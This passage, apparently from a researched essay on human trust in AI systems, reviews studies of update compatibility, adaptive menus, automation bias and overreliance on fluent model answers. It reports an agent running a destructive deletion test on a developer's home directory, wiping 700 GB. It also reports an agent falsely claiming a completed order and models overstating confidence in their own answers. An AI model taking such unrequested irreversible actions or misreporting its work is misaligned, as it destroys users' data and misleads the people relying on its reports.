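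People can learn where a system fails if its failures follow a pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with a game. Players judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. The true answers were random, so players could only learn when to trust Marvin, which might, for instance, be wrong about every blue square. Players found this easier when Marvin's errors depended on few features and occurred every time those features were present. The errors of real agents often depend on many features and occur only some of the time.

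### When the maker replaces the model

An update can make what a user has learned about a system wrong. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor is now likely to follow those mistakes, even though the new version is more accurate overall, because she still trusts the system on these patients.

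A more accurate version of a system can make the user and system together perform worse. This finding comes from a game in which players chose whether to accept answers from a system called Marvin. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting would also earn nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

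Each player judged 150 objects. After the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some players got a new version that made only errors the old one had also made, and they did better than before. Others got a version that made a new kind of error, and they did worse than if Marvin had never improved.

The payments explain how this can happen. Suppose Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in 100, all of them blue squares. A player who knows this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. The update then reduces the errors to 15, but none of them is a blue square. If she still accepts the answers for the same 80 objects, she gains $2.60 from 65 right answers and loses $2.40 on 15 wrong ones, which leaves her with 20 cents.

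In the experiment, players recovered as they learned the new pattern, because the game showed them the result of every decision. Someone whose email filer has changed gets no such feedback and may go on trusting it for months on messages it now misfiles.

Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

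compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Researchers trained simple models for three kinds of prediction on 200 examples, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements performed better, but their compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent low compatibility because it penalises new and old mistakes equally.

Their remedy adds a second penalty to training, for mistakes on cases that the old version got right:

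total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for new mistakes

When the developer increases λ, the new version keeps more of the old one's successes. Up to a point, this made updates considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that point the loss grew. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring updates to individual users, with benefits that varied widely between users.

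An update can have a high compatibility score and still do harm. If the doctor's old system was right about 950 patients in 1,000 and the new one makes 20 mistakes, all among those 950, compatibility is still about 98%, but those 20 are patients she has stopped checking. She needs to know which cases have changed, and she cannot learn that from an average.

Chatbots and agents are also hard to predict because their makers can replace the model, its hidden instructions or the tools it uses. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer apply. A company can make this retesting part of its procedures, but ordinary users would first have to know that something had changed.

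### A switch in the middle of a task

The model answering a user can also change during a session. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, because people could misuse Fable's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. The company set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, and it said they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

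In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Fable to stop other agents from filling his disk with temporary files. *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) reports that Fable wrote a clean-up script, which he said seemed over-complicated. Fable then began to review its own design critically, though he had not asked it to. The review set off the safety classifier twice, and the session passed from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

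Opus 4.8 correctly noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could lead the script to delete files elsewhere, so it wrote a new script that was supposed to delete only temporary files. To prove that the protection worked, it ran the script on Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. The protection failed, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 GB, including a week's work. Guillemot had copies of many files on GitHub, and another agent, OpenAI's Codex, rebuilt others from fragments on the disk.

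According to Tom's Hardware, the switch may have contributed to the loss. Opus 4.8 both wrote the script and ran the test, which is consistent with that explanation but does not show that Fable would have done better. Opus 5 deleted another user's home directory during a backup that month, with no reported switch. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on similar deletions by GPT-5.6, which had tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and deleted the real one by mistake. Because agents vary so much from run to run, measuring the switch's effect would require repeating Guillemot's session many times with and without it.

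Whatever caused the deletion, the switch made the session harder to predict. Guillemot had chosen Fable, and anything he had learned about its behaviour was a poor guide to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a separate fallback from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 for exchanges flagged as cybersecurity risks, so users may need to keep track of more than one such rule. An individual user also cannot rely on the 5% average, since *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench. It adds that even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering them. Guillemot first said that Fable had wiped his machine, and explained only later in the thread that Opus 4.8 had run the script.

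## Is a predictable interface better than a more accurate one?

Designers can make an intelligent interface easier to predict by giving it a simpler rule, but simple rules are often less accurate. Suppose a word processor has a toolbar with eight shortcuts. If it always holds the eight commands the user chose most recently, she will learn the rule within minutes and know without looking that a command she last used yesterday isn't there. A trained classifier might predict her next command more accurately. It could offer the column-width command just after she inserts a table, even if she hasn't changed column widths all week. But she would have to look at the toolbar every time to see what it held.

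Researchers have studied this choice mainly with menus and toolbars, because these let them set exactly how often the interface's prediction is right and time users to a fraction of a second.

### The toolbar experiment

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues varied accuracy and predictability separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008). Their 23 volunteers, all used to office software, worked in a modified version of Microsoft Word. The screen showed a picture of a button, which the participant had to find and click. The button was always in a pop-up menu, and sometimes also on an extra toolbar in the top right corner. Participants could click either copy.

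The extra toolbar held eight buttons, of which at most one changed after each click. In two of the four conditions, these were the eight most recently used buttons. In the other two, the researchers chose the buttons at random, except that they controlled how often the toolbar included the needed one. The toolbar held the needed button 50% of the time in one condition of each pair and 70% in the other. Every participant completed all four conditions, with 60 clicks in each, and the first ten clicks did not count.

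| Toolbar contents | Needed button present | Task time | Use of the toolbar when it held the button | Feeling of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 196 s | 69% | 3.19 |
| Random | 70% | 176 s | 89% | 4.27 |
| Most recently used | 50% | 199 s | 73% | 4.41 |
| Most recently used | 70% | 177 s | 84% | 5.05 |

On average, higher accuracy cut task time from 197 to 177 seconds and raised toolbar use from 71% to 86%. Predictability had no significant effect on either measure. Accuracy and predictability increased people's feeling of control by similar amounts.

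Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use, so they compared the predictable toolbar at 50% accuracy with the random one at 70%. Participants were faster with the random toolbar and found it more useful and less frustrating, although they could tell it was harder to predict.

Predictability did seem to save people some effort. Sixteen participants did extra tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. With the random toolbar, they looked there first and failed to find the button 41% of the time, about what one would expect if they checked it without knowing whether the button was there. With the recently used buttons, the figure was 34%, so they sometimes seem to have known that the button wouldn't be there. The sample was small, and skipping those glances saved too little time to show up in the task times.

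After the random conditions, 11 of the 23 participants called the toolbar random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable without being prompted. Yet participants often assumed that it had a purpose and that an algorithm was trying to guess what they needed. A user's belief that a system's behaviour has a purpose is therefore poor evidence that she understands it.

### If a mistake cost a file

Gajos and colleagues used random filling as the worst case of an algorithm that nobody can follow. This put the opaque toolbar at a disadvantage, because a real classifier behaves with some pattern and users should find it at least as easy to predict. But random mistakes are also easier to spot than a classifier's plausible ones, which worked in the toolbar's favour. The participants also had a picture of the correct button in front of them, so a plausible wrong button could hardly have fooled them.

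Each set of clicks took only two and a half to five minutes, which is long enough to learn a simple rule but too short to build the habit of reaching for a button without looking. A predictable layout should help most once people have that habit. The rest of the interface also stayed the same, with every button still in its usual menu even in the random conditions, so the experiment does not show how people would manage if the whole screen were unpredictable.

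The toolbar differed most from many intelligent interfaces in that a mistake wasted only a glance, which takes perhaps half a second. Raising the accuracy put the needed button on the toolbar about ten more times in the fifty clicks that counted, and saved 20 seconds, or about two seconds each time.

A simple model shows how the choice changes when mistakes cost more. Let *s* be what the user saves when she accepts a correct guess, and *c* what she loses when she accepts a wrong one. Suppose one component is right with probability *p*, and she has learned exactly when it fails, so she does the work herself in those cases. It saves her *ps* per task on average. Another component is right with a higher probability *a*, but she cannot tell when it is wrong and accepts everything. It saves her *as* − (1 − *a*)*c*. The more accurate component is better only if

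*c*/*s* < (*a* − *p*)/(1 − *a*)

With the toolbar's figures of 50% and 70%, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The opaque component is better as long as the loss from a mistake is less than two-thirds of the gain from a success. The loss from a wasted glance is well below that limit.

Now suppose that a correct guess saves five seconds, while a wrong one deletes a file that takes an hour to recreate. A mistake then loses 720 times as much time as a correct guess saves. An opaque component would have to be right about 99.93% of the time to beat a predictable one that is right only half the time. In the game that Bansal and colleagues used, where a wrong answer lost four times what a right one earned, an opaque assistant would need 96% accuracy to match an 80% accurate one whose failures the player fully understood.

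The model makes the predictable component look better than it is, because real users never learn its failures perfectly. It also has the user accept the opaque component's work without checking it. If she can see a wrong deletion coming and stop it, the mistake again takes only a glance to handle.

Knowing where a component fails can also let the user prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers sabotaged the players' AI teammates. One teammate stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who worked this out could lure the enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may therefore make a better teammate than a more capable one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) similarly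 propose that developers should consider goals besides accuracy when choosing between models.

Gajos and Weld (2008), in *Usable AI*, conclude from the toolbar experiment that machine learning could be useful in adaptive interfaces if it performs much better than a simple rule. They challenge AI researchers to build accurate algorithms whose behaviour also looks predictable.

### Why the menu studies disagree

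Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. In *Dynamic versus static menus*, Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989) gave 63 people 24 tasks, half with menus in a fixed order and half with menus that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. People with the changing menus were slower in the first twelve tasks, but the type of menu made no difference in the second twelve. Most participants (81%) preferred the fixed menus.

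Anyone can understand the rule "most frequent first", but to know where a given item will be, the user would have to keep count of all her past choices. A simple rule therefore makes an interface predictable only if the user can also work out its result.

Greenberg and Witten found the opposite in 1985, with a telephone directory that shortened the path to frequently used names. People were faster with it than with a fixed directory, although it rearranged itself drastically. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues suggest in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006) that this was because the directory had over a thousand entries. Nobody could have learned where they all were, so the rearrangement disrupted few habits.

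Two other papers seem to contradict each other about split menus, which put a few frequently used items at the top, above a dividing line. *Split Menus* (Sears and Shneiderman, 1994) found that these menus cut the time people took by 17% to 58% in two workplace studies. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) tested three kinds on 27 students. In the first, the top four items never changed. In the second, the system chose them from the student's recent and frequent selections, and could replace one after every selection. In the third, the students chose them.

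The tasks came from an administrative assistant's real use of Word, but the researchers replaced the command names with cities, drinks and other words so that knowing the program wouldn't help. After a practice run, the students took an average of 307 seconds to make 200 selections with the fixed menu and 332 seconds with the one the system kept changing.

Gajos and colleagues explain the conflict by the pace of change. Sears and Shneiderman's menus changed at most once per session, and frequent changes probably make a menu harder to predict. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different comparisons. Sears and Shneiderman compared their menus with alphabetical ones in a controlled experiment. Findlater and McGrenere compared their adaptive menu with a fixed split menu, whose top section they had filled with the four items the student was about to need most. The results are therefore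 compatible, since a well-chosen split menu can beat both an alphabetical menu and one that keeps rearranging itself. A real designer would not know the user's future choices, so the adaptive menu was compared with an unusually strong alternative.

Fifteen students liked the menu they arranged themselves best, eight the adaptive one and only four the fixed one, so they did not simply prefer the fastest menu. Five students made little or no useful change to the menu they could arrange, and four of those five had used it before seeing the others. The other 22 were as fast with their own arrangement as with the fixed menu.

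Accuracy explains some of the other differences between studies. In *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques* (2005), Tsandilas and schraefel had 12 people find countries in randomly ordered lists of 50. The system highlighted four or eight likely names in each list. When the highlighted names always included the right country, people took 11.7 seconds on average to complete five searches. They took 21.3 seconds when the right country was highlighted 80% of the time, and 29.1 seconds when it was highlighted 60% of the time.

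Most of this delay came from searching the whole list after a miss, but people also took longer to find countries that the system had highlighted correctly, averaging 2.7 seconds at 60% accuracy compared with 2.3 at perfect accuracy. Sometimes they overlooked the right name among the highlighted ones and searched the entire list for it. Wrong suggestions can therefore also make people slower to use later correct ones. At 60% accuracy, nine of the twelve participants believed that the system was wrong more than half the time.

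Tsandilas and schraefel also tested a version that shrank all the country names the system had not highlighted. With perfect accuracy, this version was slightly faster because the mouse had less far to travel. With imperfect accuracy, it was slower because people had to search tiny print for the country they wanted, and they made 105 wrong selections, compared with 42 when the system only highlighted names. So the harm from a wrong guess depended on how the interface displayed the options it had not picked.

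### Copying a button or moving it

The same principle applies to where an interface puts its suggestions. In their 2006 paper, Gajos and colleagues compared three ways of promoting a useful button in Word. One copied it to a separate toolbar. Another moved it from a pop-up menu to the main toolbar, pushing the neighbouring buttons along. The third left it in place and coloured it magenta. Moving buttons should have saved the most clicks, because this method promoted only those that were hard to reach.

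In the first experiment, 26 people did realistic tasks such as completing a flowchart and ranked the copying version best. Many found the magenta distracting. In the second, eight expert users clicked specified buttons as fast as they could. They were significantly faster with the copying version than with an unchanging interface. They were also faster with the moving version, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both versions worked better when the guess was right 70% of the time rather than 30%.

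These timings are only weak evidence that copying is better than moving, since the two did not differ significantly and eight people are very few. The stronger argument is that moving a button does more harm than copying it when the system guesses wrong. Suppose a user always finds Strikethrough third in a pop-up menu. If the system copies it to a side toolbar, it is still third in the menu, and a user who never needs the copy loses at most the time it takes to glance at it. If the system moves it, she opens the menu and finds it gone. The items below it have also shifted up, so she hits the wrong one when she reaches for them out of habit. Moving a button can therefore slow her down even on commands the system made no guess about.

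Windows XP's Start menu put shortcuts to frequently used programs in a separate area and left the full list unchanged. Gajos and colleagues report, from only anecdotal evidence, that it seemed to annoy few people, whereas Smart Menus, which hid commands, provoked strong reactions for and against. MailCat's three buttons, like the Start menu's shortcuts, left every folder where it was.

Copying also has a drawback, because the user now has two places to look. In the 2008 experiment, ten of the 23 participants wished the extra toolbar were closer to the original buttons. Some people in the earlier study preferred moving because the promoted button appeared near its old position, where they were likely to notice it. Gajos and colleagues suggest that a hybrid of the two designs might work even better.

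Designers can apply the idea beyond menus. An email filer could add a "Receipts" label to a message and leave it in the inbox, so that a wrong guess wouldn't hide the message. But an agent that sends a reply or pays a bill has already changed the situation by the time the user can judge the result.

### Interfaces that language models generate

Language models can now build an interface on request, such as a table for comparing flats or a calendar for planning a trip. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) describes a system that infers a user's goals by observing her, then generates interface options to suit them. The paper names unpredictability and loss of control as common pitfalls of adaptive interfaces. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026), which lets people change a mixed-reality interface by talking to it, still draws on the menu and toolbar experiments to discuss accuracy and predictability.

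No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the toolbar study with a generated interface while varying accuracy and predictability independently. Three recent studies each cover part of the question.

*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) compared generated interfaces with a fixed one. Its authors include Pattie Maes, who argued for agents in the 1997 debate. They gave 300 people an app for walking more, eating better or spending less time on screens. A language model wrote the app during the session for 240 of them, and the other 60 got a standard dashboard. The generated apps did no better than the dashboard on the measures the researchers had specified in advance. Among the generated apps, those tailored to people's interests got the highest ratings. All the ratings came from a single session, so they leave out any benefit or annoyance that would develop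 over weeks of use.

*Maru* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested stability in a system that generated a new layout for each request. Twelve people used it to plan a picnic or explore careers and graduate programmes. One version kept explicit rules about how the user had grouped, ranked and named things, and applied them to later layouts. The other received a log of the same actions but no rules. Between the first and second halves of a session, the share of layouts that users approved of fell from 74% to 61% with the rules and from 71% to 33% without them. When one participant asked the version without rules to add activities to a calendar it had made earlier, it made a new calendar instead.

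Stability caused problems when people changed the subject. One participant's "Off-campus" grouping, from her search for a picnic venue, reappeared in her food recommendations. The rules also did not make people feel noticeably more in control. The rules made the layouts both more stable and better suited to the user, so the study cannot separate the two benefits. It also used a GPT-4o model from 2024, and newer models may preserve a layout better without explicit rules.

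In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. They varied the number of failures (one, three or five) and whether the tool failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a successful diagram. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

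People may still care about predictability. Anthis and colleagues point out that a pattern of failing on simple cases is probably about as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones, so the experiment mainly varied how surprising the errors were. They propose also varying how easily people can learn the pattern. They note that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect.

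## Why do people believe the system when it is wrong?

People use calculators without checking the results, which is reasonable because a calculator is practically never wrong. They bring the same sensible habits to other systems, checking less when a system has been doing well and taking a clear explanation as a sign of knowledge. With a system that makes mistakes, these habits lead to overreliance, which means accepting its output or action when it is wrong.

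### Reliable systems get less checking

Researchers who study pilots, doctors and other users of automatic equipment distinguish complacency, which means watching a system less closely because it seems reliable, from automation bias, which means adopting a system's output without checking it independently. In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained both as problems of attention. People have limited attention, and a system that has been working well seems to need little of it.

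*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, for example by deleting an important email that her assistant labelled as junk. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as Siegler would if his assistants missed an urgent message.

Rare errors are the most likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a program that reads the amounts on invoices and misreads 20 in every 100. She checks them all and catches nine errors in ten, so two wrong amounts reach the accounts. A better version misreads three in every 100. After some weeks of finding almost no errors, she stops checking, and all three wrong amounts reach the accounts.

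Her decision may still be reasonable. If each check takes a minute, she would now spend about 37 minutes to catch each error, and most errors may take less time than that to fix later. But she is judging by the typical error, and a misplaced decimal point in a large payment could lose far more money than all the time she saved is worth.

A system's good record can also make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, right or wrong. After each conversation, the students could change their answer before learning the correct one.

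In one group of 24 students, the model argued for the right answer in the first four conversations and for a wrong one in the fifth, and 96% adopted the wrong answer. In another group of 21, the model had been right in only two of the first four conversations, and 71% adopted the wrong answer in the fifth. The groups were small, and the fifth question was one that the student had felt very unsure about. The model was also trying to persuade the students, so the figures do not measure how often people accept an ordinary assistant's mistakes.

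Experts who first make their own judgment seem harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell above or below 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. Right advice corrected a mistake in 29. Wrong advice was more persuasive than the 7% suggests, because in many of the 560 assessments the advice was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

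The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

### Automation that hides its state

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot kept compensating for the pull to the right until it no longer could. By then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

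*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) uses this case to argue that automation itself was not to blame. Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. The captain would have delegated just as much, but the officer would probably have mentioned that he had to keep correcting more and more. The autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them. On this view, the crew were taken by surprise because they got no feedback on what the autopilot was doing.

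Norman supported this with the example of a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain was flying the approach too low and did not answer when the first officer told him so. He may already have died of a heart attack, but he rarely answered such calls, so his silence did not alarm the officer. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated planes hit the ground.

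Norman thought the automation of his time had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could fly the plane, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or discuss its work as a colleague would. More alarms would not solve this, because crews already had too many unreliable ones. He wanted continual, natural feedback, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

Norman's evidence consists of accidents and thought experiments, and one of his cases suggests that feedback may not be enough. A plane was leaking fuel from one side at 35,000 feet, and the autopilot kept it level by turning the control wheel, in full view of the crew. Neither pilot noticed the wheel until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. In a later essay about automated cars, Norman put more weight on complacency. He wrote that automation is most dangerous when it does most of the job, because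 the people supervising it come to expect it to do the rest. Complacency and poor feedback are compatible explanations, since a crew has little reason to look at the wheel when the autopilot is reliable, and nothing draws their attention to it if the autopilot is silent.

Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) used the term "automation surprises" for cases in which an automatic flight system does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) report the questions pilots ask when this happens, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" For example, a crew may believe they have set the plane to descend when the system is in a different mode. They usually discover this when the plane flies past the point where the descent should have begun, not from the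 displays, so they may have little time to recover.

According to Woods and Sarter, a system is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, they have gaps in their mental model of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions were present when the agent deleted the developer's 48,000 files. It ran a script of its own, the developer did not expect it to follow links, and nothing warned him until it had finished. In aviation, most surprises have no serious consequences, because expert crews notice the odd behaviour and correct it.

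### Fluent answers

Unlike Norman's autopilot, a chatbot gives plenty of commentary, but much of what makes that commentary convincing has little to do with whether the answer is right.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, but users normally don't see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model's text conveys this confidence. They showed 122 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. For short trivia questions, they measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its answer was true and reading the probability it gave to "true".

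The table compares how well the model's hidden confidence and people's estimates distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. As in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and type of question | Model's hidden confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

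The models' probabilities helped indicate which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed very little of this information. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the models' answers on it.

People also overestimated the models' overall accuracy, but this result is less certain. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately chose many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Even someone with an accurate idea of the models' performance on ordinary questions would have overestimated their accuracy on these. This problem does not affect the scores in the table, which do not depend on average accuracy.

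In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

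Wording also had a strong effect, and a more useful one. People trusted an answer less if it began "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even so, they did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because they didn't know enough to correct the answers they doubted.

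A small test with GPT-5 complicates the finding about length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 of the model's answers to reasoning questions. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. By their estimate, people caught 25% of the wrong answers when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. There were only two or three wrong answers for each length, so the particular questions may explain much of the difference. The planted conclusions also contradicted the reasoning before them, and a very short answer contains little reasoning to check the conclusion against.

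Jones and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a fluent argument can persuade people of a wrong answer. In their third experiment, 420 students ended with a question they had each answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Some then saw a single message stating that the other answer was correct, and 17% of them switched to it. Others had a conversation in which GPT-4.5 argued for that answer, and 42% of them switched.

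The model can have this effect even when people recognise it as an AI system. In a fourth experiment, participants discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant as their adviser, and in the end agreed with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI system. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. Across the experiments, flattery was also correlated with successful persuasion, but the researchers did not randomise it, so it may not have been the cause.

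People's impression of an answer can also depend on cues outside it, such as how long it takes to arrive. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people found responses more thoughtful when they took 9 to 20 seconds to arrive than when they took 2. Their trust in the responses hardly changed, though, so seeming more thoughtful does not always make a response more believable.

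### Judging one ability by another

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question before using it, so people try a few and generalise as they would with a person. For example, a person who can solve problems in multivariable calculus can almost certainly solve easier ones in single-variable calculus.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how the same inference can make a more capable model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user gives the first model only arithmetic and the second all her mathematics. If she has 100 questions of each type, the first model gets all 100 of its questions right, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. She is worse off with the second if a wrong answer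 harms her more than a right one helps her.

They express this by letting people's choices enter the measure of performance:

performance in use = Σ h(x) × t(x)

Here h(x) is the share of the user's questions that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Standard tests hold h fixed. In the example, the user sees the second model do well and then asks a different mix of questions, which changes h. As a result, the second model's performance in use is 2/3, compared with 1 for the first model.

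To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked them how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, but the changes they did make followed patterns that a computer could learn to predict. The researchers used these predictions to estimate how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences. They did worse when the consequences were serious, because a short interaction made people overconfident about them. The choices were simulated and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's models could rank differently.

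People expect an AI system that does well or badly on one task to do the same on others, and *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they kept expecting this even after seeing evidence against it. Language models' performance is often uneven across tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that can define "metaphor" correctly but is bad at identifying which texts contain one.

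Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people also judge a system by what humans find difficult. They draw strong conclusions from a success on a task that is hard for people, and from a failure on one that is easy. Someone who has watched a model solve an olympiad problem may therefore trust it too much to count the chairs in a photograph. Someone who first sees it miscount the chairs may not try it on the olympiad problem. Anthis and colleagues found no such effect in their diagram experiment, perhaps because participants saw ten attempts at the same kind of task and could count the failures.

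### The agent's own report

A user who delegates a whole task often has no evidence that it succeeded except the agent's own report. Kimi-K3, for instance, falsely reported that it had completed the Sweetgreen order.

Such a report is a poor check because it comes from the same component that made the mistake. If the agent has misread a page as a confirmation, its report will repeat the misreading. Asking the agent whether it is sure may not help much either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may happen because, once a model has written an answer, the text most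 likely to follow is text that supports it.

Models also overrate their chances before they start. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three companies to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks, and every one predicted more successes than it achieved. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five out of six leading models either carried no information about whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. That was a single, unusual task, but it shows that the hidden probabilities Steyvers and colleagues used can be much more informative than stated confidence. A reasoning trace is no more reliable as a record, because it need not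 reflect the computation that produced the answer (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026).

Making reports more accurate helps, but it also makes the remaining false ones more believable. Suppose an agent completes 80 tasks out of 100 and reports success on all of them. Its reports don't help a user tell the successes from the failures, and if she discovers this, she will check the work herself. If a new version reports 15 of its 20 failures, 80 of its 85 reports of success are true. She now has good reason to believe them, and is less likely to find the five that are false.

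### Giving up on a useful system

People also make the opposite error, called disuse, when they leave a system unused though it would help. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common cause. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for an unwarranted reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. The bookkeeper would make this error if, after one embarrassing misreading, she typed in every amount by hand and got five in a hundred wrong, compared with the program's three.

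In some settings, people are more likely to reject a system's correct advice than to accept its wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants first made an identification themselves and then received advice, sometimes from an AI system. When the AI's advice contradicted them, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets accepted less wrong advice than the public did, but were just as reluctant to take correct advice. Something in their training protected them from automation bias but did not help them recognise when the system was right.

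This seems to conflict with how readily the students adopted GPT-4.5's wrong answers. One difference is that many of those students had little idea of the answer. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they estimated that a person who was right but only 50% confident had an 82% chance of switching to the wrong answer when given a model's argument for it. At 90% confidence, the chance was 60%. The students also received an argument tailored to their replies, which is harder to dismiss than a plain recommendation.

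Overreliance is therefore most likely when people know little about the question, when checking takes a lot of work and when errors leave no visible sign. Disuse is most likely when people have a firm opinion of their own and the system's errors are easy to notice. People may even exaggerate such errors, as most participants did in Tsandilas and schraefel's test of highlighted names.

The same system can lead users to trust it both too little and too much. A user may start to ignore an email assistant's alerts because it keeps marking advertisements as urgent. She may still trust it when it reports that nothing needs her attention, because she never sees the messages it misses.

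### Does experience help?

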